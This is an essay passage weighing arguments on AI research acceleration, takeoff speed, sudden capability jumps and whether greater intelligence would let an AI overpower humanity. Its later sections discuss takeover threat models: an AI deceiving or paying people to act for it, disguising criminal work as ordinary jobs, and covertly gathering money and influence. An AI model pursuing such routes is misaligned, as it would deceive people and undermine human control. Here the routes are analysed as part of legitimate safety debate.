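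Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company's overall pace would increase by much less. Under Davidson and Houlden's middle assumptions, pace scales with labour to the power of 0.3, so a 12-fold gain in labour makes the pace about 2.1 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate, though the polls are so imprecise that the match may be luck. On the same assumption, doubling the pace again would require a further increase of about tenfold in employees' productivity.

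#### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it, which they did.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right that rivals could copy the methods, the speed-up is probably not just a result of how Anthropic scores its models. But this is an inference from what a company chose to hide, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had more than one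 plausible interpretation.

The redactions are especially unfortunate for the debate over bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed the analysis behind METR's current view of them. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power, including computing power for experiments, would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This bears directly on the objection that researchers will end up waiting for large tests. However, METR changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and says it isn't confident in its current view.

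### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends in part on figures that are not fully public.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

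In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right to me, because the public wording was accurate but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it.

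METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands in relation to the policy.

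A factor of 2 has no special significance in the growth model. A speedup to 1.3 times the old pace could start an explosion if each gain led to a larger one, and a speedup to three times the old pace could still fade. The threshold is useful as a warning, but crossing it wouldn't establish the self-improvement step in the argument.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers can be checked by computer or against a marking scheme. Research also involves deciding which question to ask and whether a result means anything. METR says that AI at Anthropic mostly assists people and can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, although there are signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

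METR's later tests show the same gap. Its "time horizon" measures how long a task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes people. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker where a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

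The writer Ramez Naam had raised a similar doubt in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), which read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If models are getting better at benchmarks but not at the research itself, the self-improvement loop is missing a step. Naam's reading doesn't contradict METR's, since the two concern different companies and different kinds of task. A laboratory could also be moving faster despite flat scores, because AI may save its researchers a great deal of time on routine work long before it can do a real research task alone. But flat scores are evidence against the idea that AI is about to take over the rest of the research.

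### Is AI research checkable enough to automate?

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks that these weaknesses matter less than they seem to. He accepts that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, but argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many measures of success that a computer can check. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while it is still poor at most other jobs, and that research would then produce more generally capable systems. He imagines one year of progress equal to the gap between GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and GPT-6.

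His clearest example is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers measure the model's errors on text held back from training. Patel also suggests testing how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a system trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

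Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody has to define a measure before a system can improve on it. She argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a score that a system can't cheat. A poor measure may look fine at first and take a lot of work to fix later. Scores often stop tracking what they were meant to measure once people or machines work hard to raise them. This problem could well get worse in an automated laboratory, where thousands of systems would be trying to raise the same scores.

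Patel replies that good measures already exist and that improvements in learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works for generating text and images. Reasoning models were first developed on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and they are now useful in many other fields.

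These examples show that a gain on a narrow test *can* carry over. But they are famous because they succeeded, so we can't learn from them how often a promising idea fails outside the test where it first looked good. If such failures are common, the laboratory still has to run large experiments to find out which ideas work.

Patel's argument about data has better support. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so it is the sort of work an automated researcher could take over.

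Still, METR's test of AI-designed evaluations supports Wu, since she calls designing a good evaluation the hard part. People could keep supplying the measures while AI does the rest, which might be enough for a large speed-up. But the loop would then run only as fast as people could invent new measures and notice when the old ones had stopped working.

If Patel is right, METR's focus on well-specified tasks is also less of a limitation than it appears, because the self-improvement loop could run on well-specified research alone. That focus would still be a good reason to doubt that AI is improving twice as fast at everything.

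### Why one speed-up isn't compounding

Suppose AI assistants double a laboratory's pace of progress. The table shows three ways its progress could continue after that. The numbers are invented and give progress in years at the old pace.

| | The gain fades | The gain stays the same | The gain compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second year | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Third year | 1.4 | 2 | 4.5 |
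| Total | 5.1 | 6 | 9.5 |

Which of these happens depends on whether AI labour improves faster than ideas get harder to find. All three laboratories look identical after one year, and METR's data on the faster pace cover only about a year, so they can't yet distinguish between the three cases.

AI progress can speed up greatly without any feedback from AI to AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The pace nearly doubled because people had found a better method.

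Epoch AI also tested how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them. One was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. On three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, but along a steady trend.

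A speed-up from a new method can also be temporary. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, because spending on reinforcement learning could not keep growing as quickly once it made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR had seen no such slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, but the prediction extends through 2027.

Totals for the whole industry can also mislead when the mix of companies changes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it. The same thing could happen to a record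 of the best AI models if a faster-improving company took the lead.

Economists have begun to study whether the feedback can sustain itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a model of it in a note for METR in July 2026, and in September Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. That estimate is compatible with METR's later finding, because AI can double the pace of research even if the better models that result add less and less to that pace.

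### What a second step would have to show

A second measurement would support the self-improvement link only if it found that the pace had risen again, to well above twice the old rate. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, METR could hardly distinguish an increase from 1.9 to 2.5 from no change, but an increase to 4 would be much easier to detect. METR would also need to keep the same benchmarks and assumptions about difficulty, because changing those assumptions alone can move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

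Even a large new rise might have little to do with AI if Anthropic had meanwhile hired many more researchers, bought computing power faster or found another method as important as reasoning. The best evidence that AI was the cause would be that research sped up after employees began using a better model, and sped up again after they received the next one. METR already collects the dates when each model became available to most employees, so it could look for this pattern.

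A second doubling would also test the objection about bottlenecks. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double research effort. A severe bottleneck is therefore just about compatible with one doubling of the pace, but would not be compatible with two unless computing power for experiments had also grown faster.

There are hints of a further rise. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because of evidence that some growth rates have increased again recently, but that evidence isn't public in any detail. Employees' estimates of their own productivity also doubled within months, but those estimates come from emoji votes.

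METR is now better placed to repeat the measurement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and broad access to its internal systems since October. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions.

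## Would capability arrive in a sudden jump?

Overall AI capability probably won't arrive suddenly, but individual abilities can, and a system may be harmless only because it lacks one of them.

A sudden jump would matter mainly because people would lose the warning they would otherwise get. If systems that can almost overpower people appear years before systems that can do it, people will see failed attempts and have time to respond. After a large enough jump, the first serious attempt might succeed.

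Progress can also be very fast without a jump. On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith points out that in about three years AI went from failing to add numbers reliably to solving problems too hard for human mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects that at the present steady rate, AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Proving that there will be no jump would therefore leave most of the scaling step unrefuted.

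### Apes, thresholds and the "sharp left turn"

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and the two brains have much the same plan. Yet humans have developed technology far beyond the sticks chimpanzees use to fish for termites, and have travelled to the Moon. If a modest change to a brain can produce such a large gain in ability, perhaps a modest change to an AI can too. In the simplest version of this view, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, a single key insight takes AI from far below the human level to that level or beyond, with nothing in between.

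Capability could jump without a key insight if abilities are much more useful together than apart. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Improving reliability on single steps by about a quarter, from 80% to 99%, therefore raises the success rate of whole attacks about seventyfold.

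Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems will start to work really well in fields far outside their training, including fields that let them reshape the world. He argues that their training for good behaviour won't carry over to those fields along with their capability. The usual explanation is that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not bad aims. A system that misunderstands chemistry will see its experiments fail, but one with the wrong aims can succeed at everything it tries. Humans are again the precedent. Their intelligence worked for rocketry, which their ancestors never needed, but the drives that once reliably led to children did not stop them from inventing contraception.

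Soares makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. Training for good behaviour might fail in new situations even if capability grew gradually, and capability might jump suddenly without that training failing. Only his claim about capability is a reason to expect a sudden jump.

### Small innovations and slightly worse versions

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that progress comes mostly from many small innovations by many people and firms, who copy and buy from one another, so a single project could leap far ahead only by out-innovating everyone else combined. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes. But his argument about innovation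 doesn't depend on uploading, and it fits Patel and Han's finding that better data has improved language models more than better designs have.

Paul Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. He argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military capability as the better version would. The incredibly intelligent AI would then arrive among rivals nearly as capable.

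Christiano also has a good reply to the argument from apes. Evolution was not selecting for technology, so easy improvements in that direction went unused for millions of years. When toolmaking and learning from others began to improve survival and reproduction, selection produced those improvements quickly. AI companies want useful ability from the beginning, so they make the easy improvements as they go. However, this reply covers only the abilities that companies are trying to improve, and an ability that nobody sells or measures could still appear as abruptly as technology did among apes.

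Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and similarly doubles over eight years before it doubles within two. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, includes this definition in its account of takeoff speeds.

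This is faster than the word "slow" suggests. Suppose the output of human workers grows by 3% a year, AI can do any of their work, and AI's output triples every year. The numbers below are invented, with human output in year 4 set at 100.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
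| 4 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

World output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in one year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But an economist in year 1 would see growth of only 6%, and four years later the economy would be doubling annually. AI's own growth rate never rises, and the takeoff looks sudden only because AI starts as a tiny part of the economy.

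A more serious weakness of the test is that it measures the economy. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay ordinary until a system kills everyone. If he is right, output would never double in four years, and the takeoff would fail the test even if capability had risen smoothly inside laboratories that didn't release their systems widely. So the test is a good guide to how much the world will have changed before the most powerful AI arrives, but not to whether capability jumped.

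### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 technological trends, including bridge spans, ship sizes and the strength of chess programs. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a device that reaches 800 now has delivered 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

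Twenty of the 38 trends had a discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. In some cases, though, the trend before the jump was too irregular for a departure from it to mean much. Only 12 trends had a discontinuity of more than a hundred years that was a clear break from a well-defined trend, and ten events account for all of them. The researchers looked for likely jumps, so 12 in 38 is a loose upper bound on how often technologies of this kind jump that far.

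Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that about 14% of all progress in these trends came from the large, clear jumps. If AI resembled them, any particular milestone, such as doing AI research without people, would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of arriving in such a jump. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate, though Grace notes that two trends are very little evidence.

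The causes of the jumps are more informative than their number. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. It could fly only a few hundred feet, so ships kept the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Planes' speed and range had both grown gradually, but the record jumped because planes couldn't compete for it until they could fly the whole distance.

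The first flights across an ocean show a limit of Christiano's argument. A slightly worse version did come first, since some planes could already fly most of the way, but they were useless for crossing the ocean. But somebody who tracked both speed and range could have predicted the jump. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missiles. A missile that coasts most of the way must go extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so the speed record for delivering a weapon was bound to leap once rockets had the range.

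Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 11 had a discontinuity of more than a hundred years. None of the six trends that tracked roughly what a product was for had one. Christiano would expect this, because people work hardest to improve the measures they care about most and leave fewer easy gains there.

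Even the size of a jump can depend on which curve the analyst extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. An intelligence explosion could likewise look like a jump to one forecaster and like the expected continuation to another. (Ships did not become infinitely large. Builders apparently took forty years to produce a bigger one.)

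### Emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023 researchers had a similar argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, listed "emergent abilities" in 2022. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, small models did no better than chance, but larger models suddenly did well. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted this jump.

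Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. If a test accepts only a perfect answer, a model that gets four digits out of five right scores the same as one that gets none. The same arithmetic applies to the 20-step cyberattack. When Schaeffer's team gave credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden improvement became smooth.

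Later results partly support both views. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until models reached a certain level of text prediction, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In the same year Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability. So some thresholds are real, but developers who look for them can predict at least a few.

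Schaeffer's point is less reassuring about danger than it first seems. Partial credit is a sensible way to track a model's improvement, but a cyberattack that fails at the nineteenth step is still a failed attack.

### A jump on one test in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50%. By early September, the best score under the standard conditions was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

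There was no comparable jump on broad measures. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and its rise from 158.6 in early March 2026 to 162.5 in early June was close to that rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released 11 weeks after GPT-5.5, scored only 2.4 points higher on the index, or about two months of normal progress. But Alberto points out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.43% to 7.8%. On another broad index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but only matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

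Part of the explanation is the way ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score. For each level that a model completes, the score is the square of the number of actions a typical successful person needs divided by the number the model needs. A model that takes twice as many actions therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more, and the fifth is worth five times as much as the first. Suppose that each new model completes one more level than the last and wastes somewhat fewer actions (the figures are again invented):

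| Levels completed, out of five | Actions per level, compared with a person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3 times | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2 times | 10% |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 30% |
| 5 | 1.25 times | 64% |

Steady improvement at the games can by itself produce a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply, but it can't fully explain the jump. ARC Prize had expected AI to use many more actions than people do to solve levels, but found that once a leading model works out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The main change must therefore have been in how many games the models could work out. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability.

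The step was less surprising than its two endpoints suggest. The odds corresponding to the score rose about twentyfold in the 11 weeks between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and about twentyfold again in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. At the earlier pace, Astra's score would have arrived about three weeks later than it did. Two intervals are weak evidence of a trend, but in July, when the score was 7.8%, Alberto had noted that it would reach the test's maximum by the end of the year if the trend continued. The rise from almost nothing that spring was harder to foresee.

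Some of the ability also existed before it appeared in the official scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, which are easier than those used for the official scores. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves when the record got long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on its own semi-private games, where Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features.

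### Which measure matters for danger?

A broad index can rise steadily even if the abilities it measures appear suddenly, as long as they appear at different times. If a hundred skills each appeared overnight, on dates spread evenly over five years, their average would rise in an almost straight line. Epoch AI's index is therefore weak evidence about when a particular skill will appear, though it is good evidence about general progress.

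If a system needs a wide range of skills to overpower people, the broad index is the better guide, at least until it lacks only one or two of them. If one skill is enough, such as carrying out a long cyberattack unaided, only tests of that skill and its components will give warning. The components matter most, as range and speed did for planes, because the score for the complete attack may stay near zero and then rise suddenly. Whether any single skill could be enough depends on what intelligence can achieve in the world.

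AI Impacts' standard for a jump is also far too high for this purpose. At 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity on Epoch AI's index would be 140 points, nearly four times the gap between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A jump of two years' progress, like going from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 overnight, would fall far short of that standard but would still give governments and safety researchers no time to adjust.

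Epoch AI's data may contain a smaller jump. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and one of them, o1-mini, beat the three-month-old record by 6.6 points. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning improve by 6 points a year, so this was about a year's progress in three months. The scores are uncertain enough that the real jump may have been half that size. The possible jump came at the start of the reasoning models' faster trend, and Grace noticed the same pattern in older technologies. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in pace, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She made this observation quickly and says somebody should check it. If it holds for AI, even a modest jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

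Capability can also jump without a new model. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score required no extra training, and other users could have switched them on. A laboratory that tests a model only under standard conditions could judge it harmless, then discover months later, through someone else's software, capabilities that its tests had missed.

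## How much power does greater intelligence give?

An AI could reason far better than any person and still fail to take control from humanity, but the scaling step includes the claim that it would succeed. Humanity has never faced such an AI, so both sides have to argue from comparisons with people and animals, and from tests of particular skills.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Arguments about superintelligence often place species along a line and put AI far beyond the human end. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence isn't well defined across species or measurable on one scale. They think the important property is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors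 but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

The scaling step in the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, an AI could be superhuman at mathematics and hopeless at judging whom to trust. But a system very good at research, strategy and persuasion would be dangerous whether or not one faculty produced all three, and developers can train a model on many skills at once.

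This reply leaves Chalmers's question open, though. If skill at programming explodes, skill at strategy and persuasion may not rise with it.

### Clever individuals and large societies

Greater intelligence doesn't obviously bring power even among existing creatures. Grace points out that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace doubts that people are too similar in ability for this comparison to mean much, because the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while an amateur may be only 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random.

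These examples compare individuals who act separately and share the same society and technology. They are better evidence against one clever system taking over than against a million coordinated systems doing so.

Grace's argument about shared knowledge is harder to answer. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of people have discovered and passed on. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever mathematician, working on it. So we shouldn't expect a system somewhat cleverer than a person to produce what a society produces.

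Defenders of the scaling link answer that AI would itself be the size of a society. A laboratory can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, and each copy may think much faster than a person. To illustrate, suppose the Manhattan Project used 300,000 person-years of work. Ten thousand copies, each working 30 times as fast as a person, could do 300,000 person-years of thinking in one year. Grace accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks a lot depends on how much thinking AI does in total, and how much of it serves the AI's own goals. If all AI systems together amount to one von Neumann, they probably can't take over, but if they amount to a million human civilisations, they probably can.

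However, most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran its plants, and faster thinking could not have done that work.

### Things that nobody can predict

Weather is *chaotic*, meaning that small errors in measuring it today grow exponentially in the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, which takes about 20 days. Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only another 20 days, and adding 20 more requires a further thousandfold improvement, so even a much more intelligent forecaster would soon reach the same limit.

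AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard to forecast as next month's weather. On this view, even a superintelligence could do little better than give the stronger team a 60% chance of winning. If that is right, a long plan that depends on how millions of people will react is likely to go wrong, no matter how clever the planner is.

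But a planner that can react quickly doesn't need to see far ahead, because it can take a step, look at the result and choose again. It also only has to predict better than its opponents, who face the same chaos. And small advantages add up if there are enough chances to use them. Someone who stakes a tenth of their current money on each of a thousand even-money bets will typically end up with about 150 times what they started with if they win 55% of the bets, but will lose almost everything if they win 50%.

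A gambler who wins 55% of his bets needs about a thousand of them to rely on that edge, and he has to survive losing 450. An AI that people catch halfway through an attempt to seize power may not get a second try. Unpredictability is therefore a good objection to the claim that an AI could take power through a single secret plan, but a much weaker objection to the claim that it could gradually accumulate money and influence.

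### Experiments that take time

A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer is. Grace describes a possible future in which AI brings a brief golden age of science, after which progress is very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck. She gives medicine as an example of a field where it was not.

A better scientist could choose more informative experiments, run many of them at once, simulate some and get more out of old data. The last two help only as far as the simulations are accurate and the old data contain the answer. Defenders of the argument have a more troubling reply: a system seeking power doesn't need to advance all of science. It might find a destructive use for existing knowledge, and a weapon doesn't need to be proven safe for patients as a drug does. The weapon would still have to work, though, and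 new devices often fail on first use.

Slow experiments are thus a strong reason to doubt Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI soon has molecular factories, but little reason to doubt a takeover that relies on existing technology.

### Chips, power stations and the people who run them

AI systems run on chips that people make, in data centers that people maintain and supply with electricity, so a system that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working.

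It could wait until robots can do these jobs, or it could get people to do what it needs by paying, persuading or deceiving them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes persuasion as a threat to human control over AI, since a system that can't yet act in the world could convince people to act for it.

A system that can hold millions of conversations doesn't have to convince most people. Suppose, using invented rates, that it asks a million people to help with something plainly criminal and one in ten thousand agrees. It then has a hundred helpers. But if just one in a thousand of those who refuse reports the request, the authorities receive about a thousand reports. Large-scale recruitment would therefore work much better if the AI could disguise the work as an ordinary job.

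An AI would need money to offer people ordinary jobs. Grace notes that AI systems may have no wages, property or legal rights, and that the income from their work will probably go to their owners. An AI in that position would have to steal, find an owner willing to act for it, or covertly exert some influence through the work people ask it to do.

AI's dependence on people also matters more for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who argues that AI will cause extinction has to explain why scattered populations, living in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any disaster. People might hand over one decision after another until their institutions could no longer manage without AI and they had no realistic way back. They would keep working in factories and power stations throughout.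 So the need for human workers is a good objection to sudden extinction, but not to a gradual loss of control, because people might come to depend on AI as much as it depends on them.

### Defenders would have AI too

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. A government facing a hostile AI system would have powerful systems of its own. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing equally incredible AI defence lawyers, with little change in the result.

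Chess is a hard case for this view, because a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think doesn't matter for most tasks. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the overall system. Grace adds that the delay of consulting a tool matters little for a large, one-off decision, such as using a calculator before buying a house. The delay matters much more when the situation changes from minute to minute, as it might during a cyberattack.

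A bigger problem with relying on friendly AI is that the defenders have to be able to trust it. If a government defends itself with copies of the hostile model, or with models trained in the same way, those models may have the same bad goals. People could insist on approving every action, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that in most cases the approval would become a formality or the system would lose out to a less safe one. They prefer auditing, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Those methods may well be enough against a system that is no better than its overseers at influencing people, which is one reason their predictions about persuasion matter.

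### Two predictions

Unlike most critics of superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor named tasks on which AI should not get far ahead of humans. They predicted that it "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They think both tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error and that people are already close to the limit.

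They also admitted that the predictions needed to be more precise. It isn't clear, for example, how much to allow for the limited patience of people trying to persuade someone.

#### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February 2026 that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI was level with *superforecasters*, the people with the best forecasting records.

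The cup is weaker evidence than it sounds. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* suggests that AI systems may mostly copy prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in defending human forecasters, but a correlation this high still deserves weight. *Not So Fast* also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI did only as well as the market at predicting American interest-rate decisions.

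The forecasting prediction has held so far. AI has matched very good human forecasters but hasn't meaningfully outperformed them, and the comparison was with individuals in a tournament, not teams with tools. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* expects us to learn within a year or two whether people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. If they are, AI will level off at or slightly above their standard. Otherwise, it will keep improving.

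How much power an AI gains from forecasting may depend more on the type of question it can answer than on its overall score. Someone planning a takeover needs to know what will happen if they take a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there think AI still trails the best superforecasters on such questions, even though it equals or beats top humans on ordinary ones.

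#### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

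The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later coached 43 of them with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead, in points |
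|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

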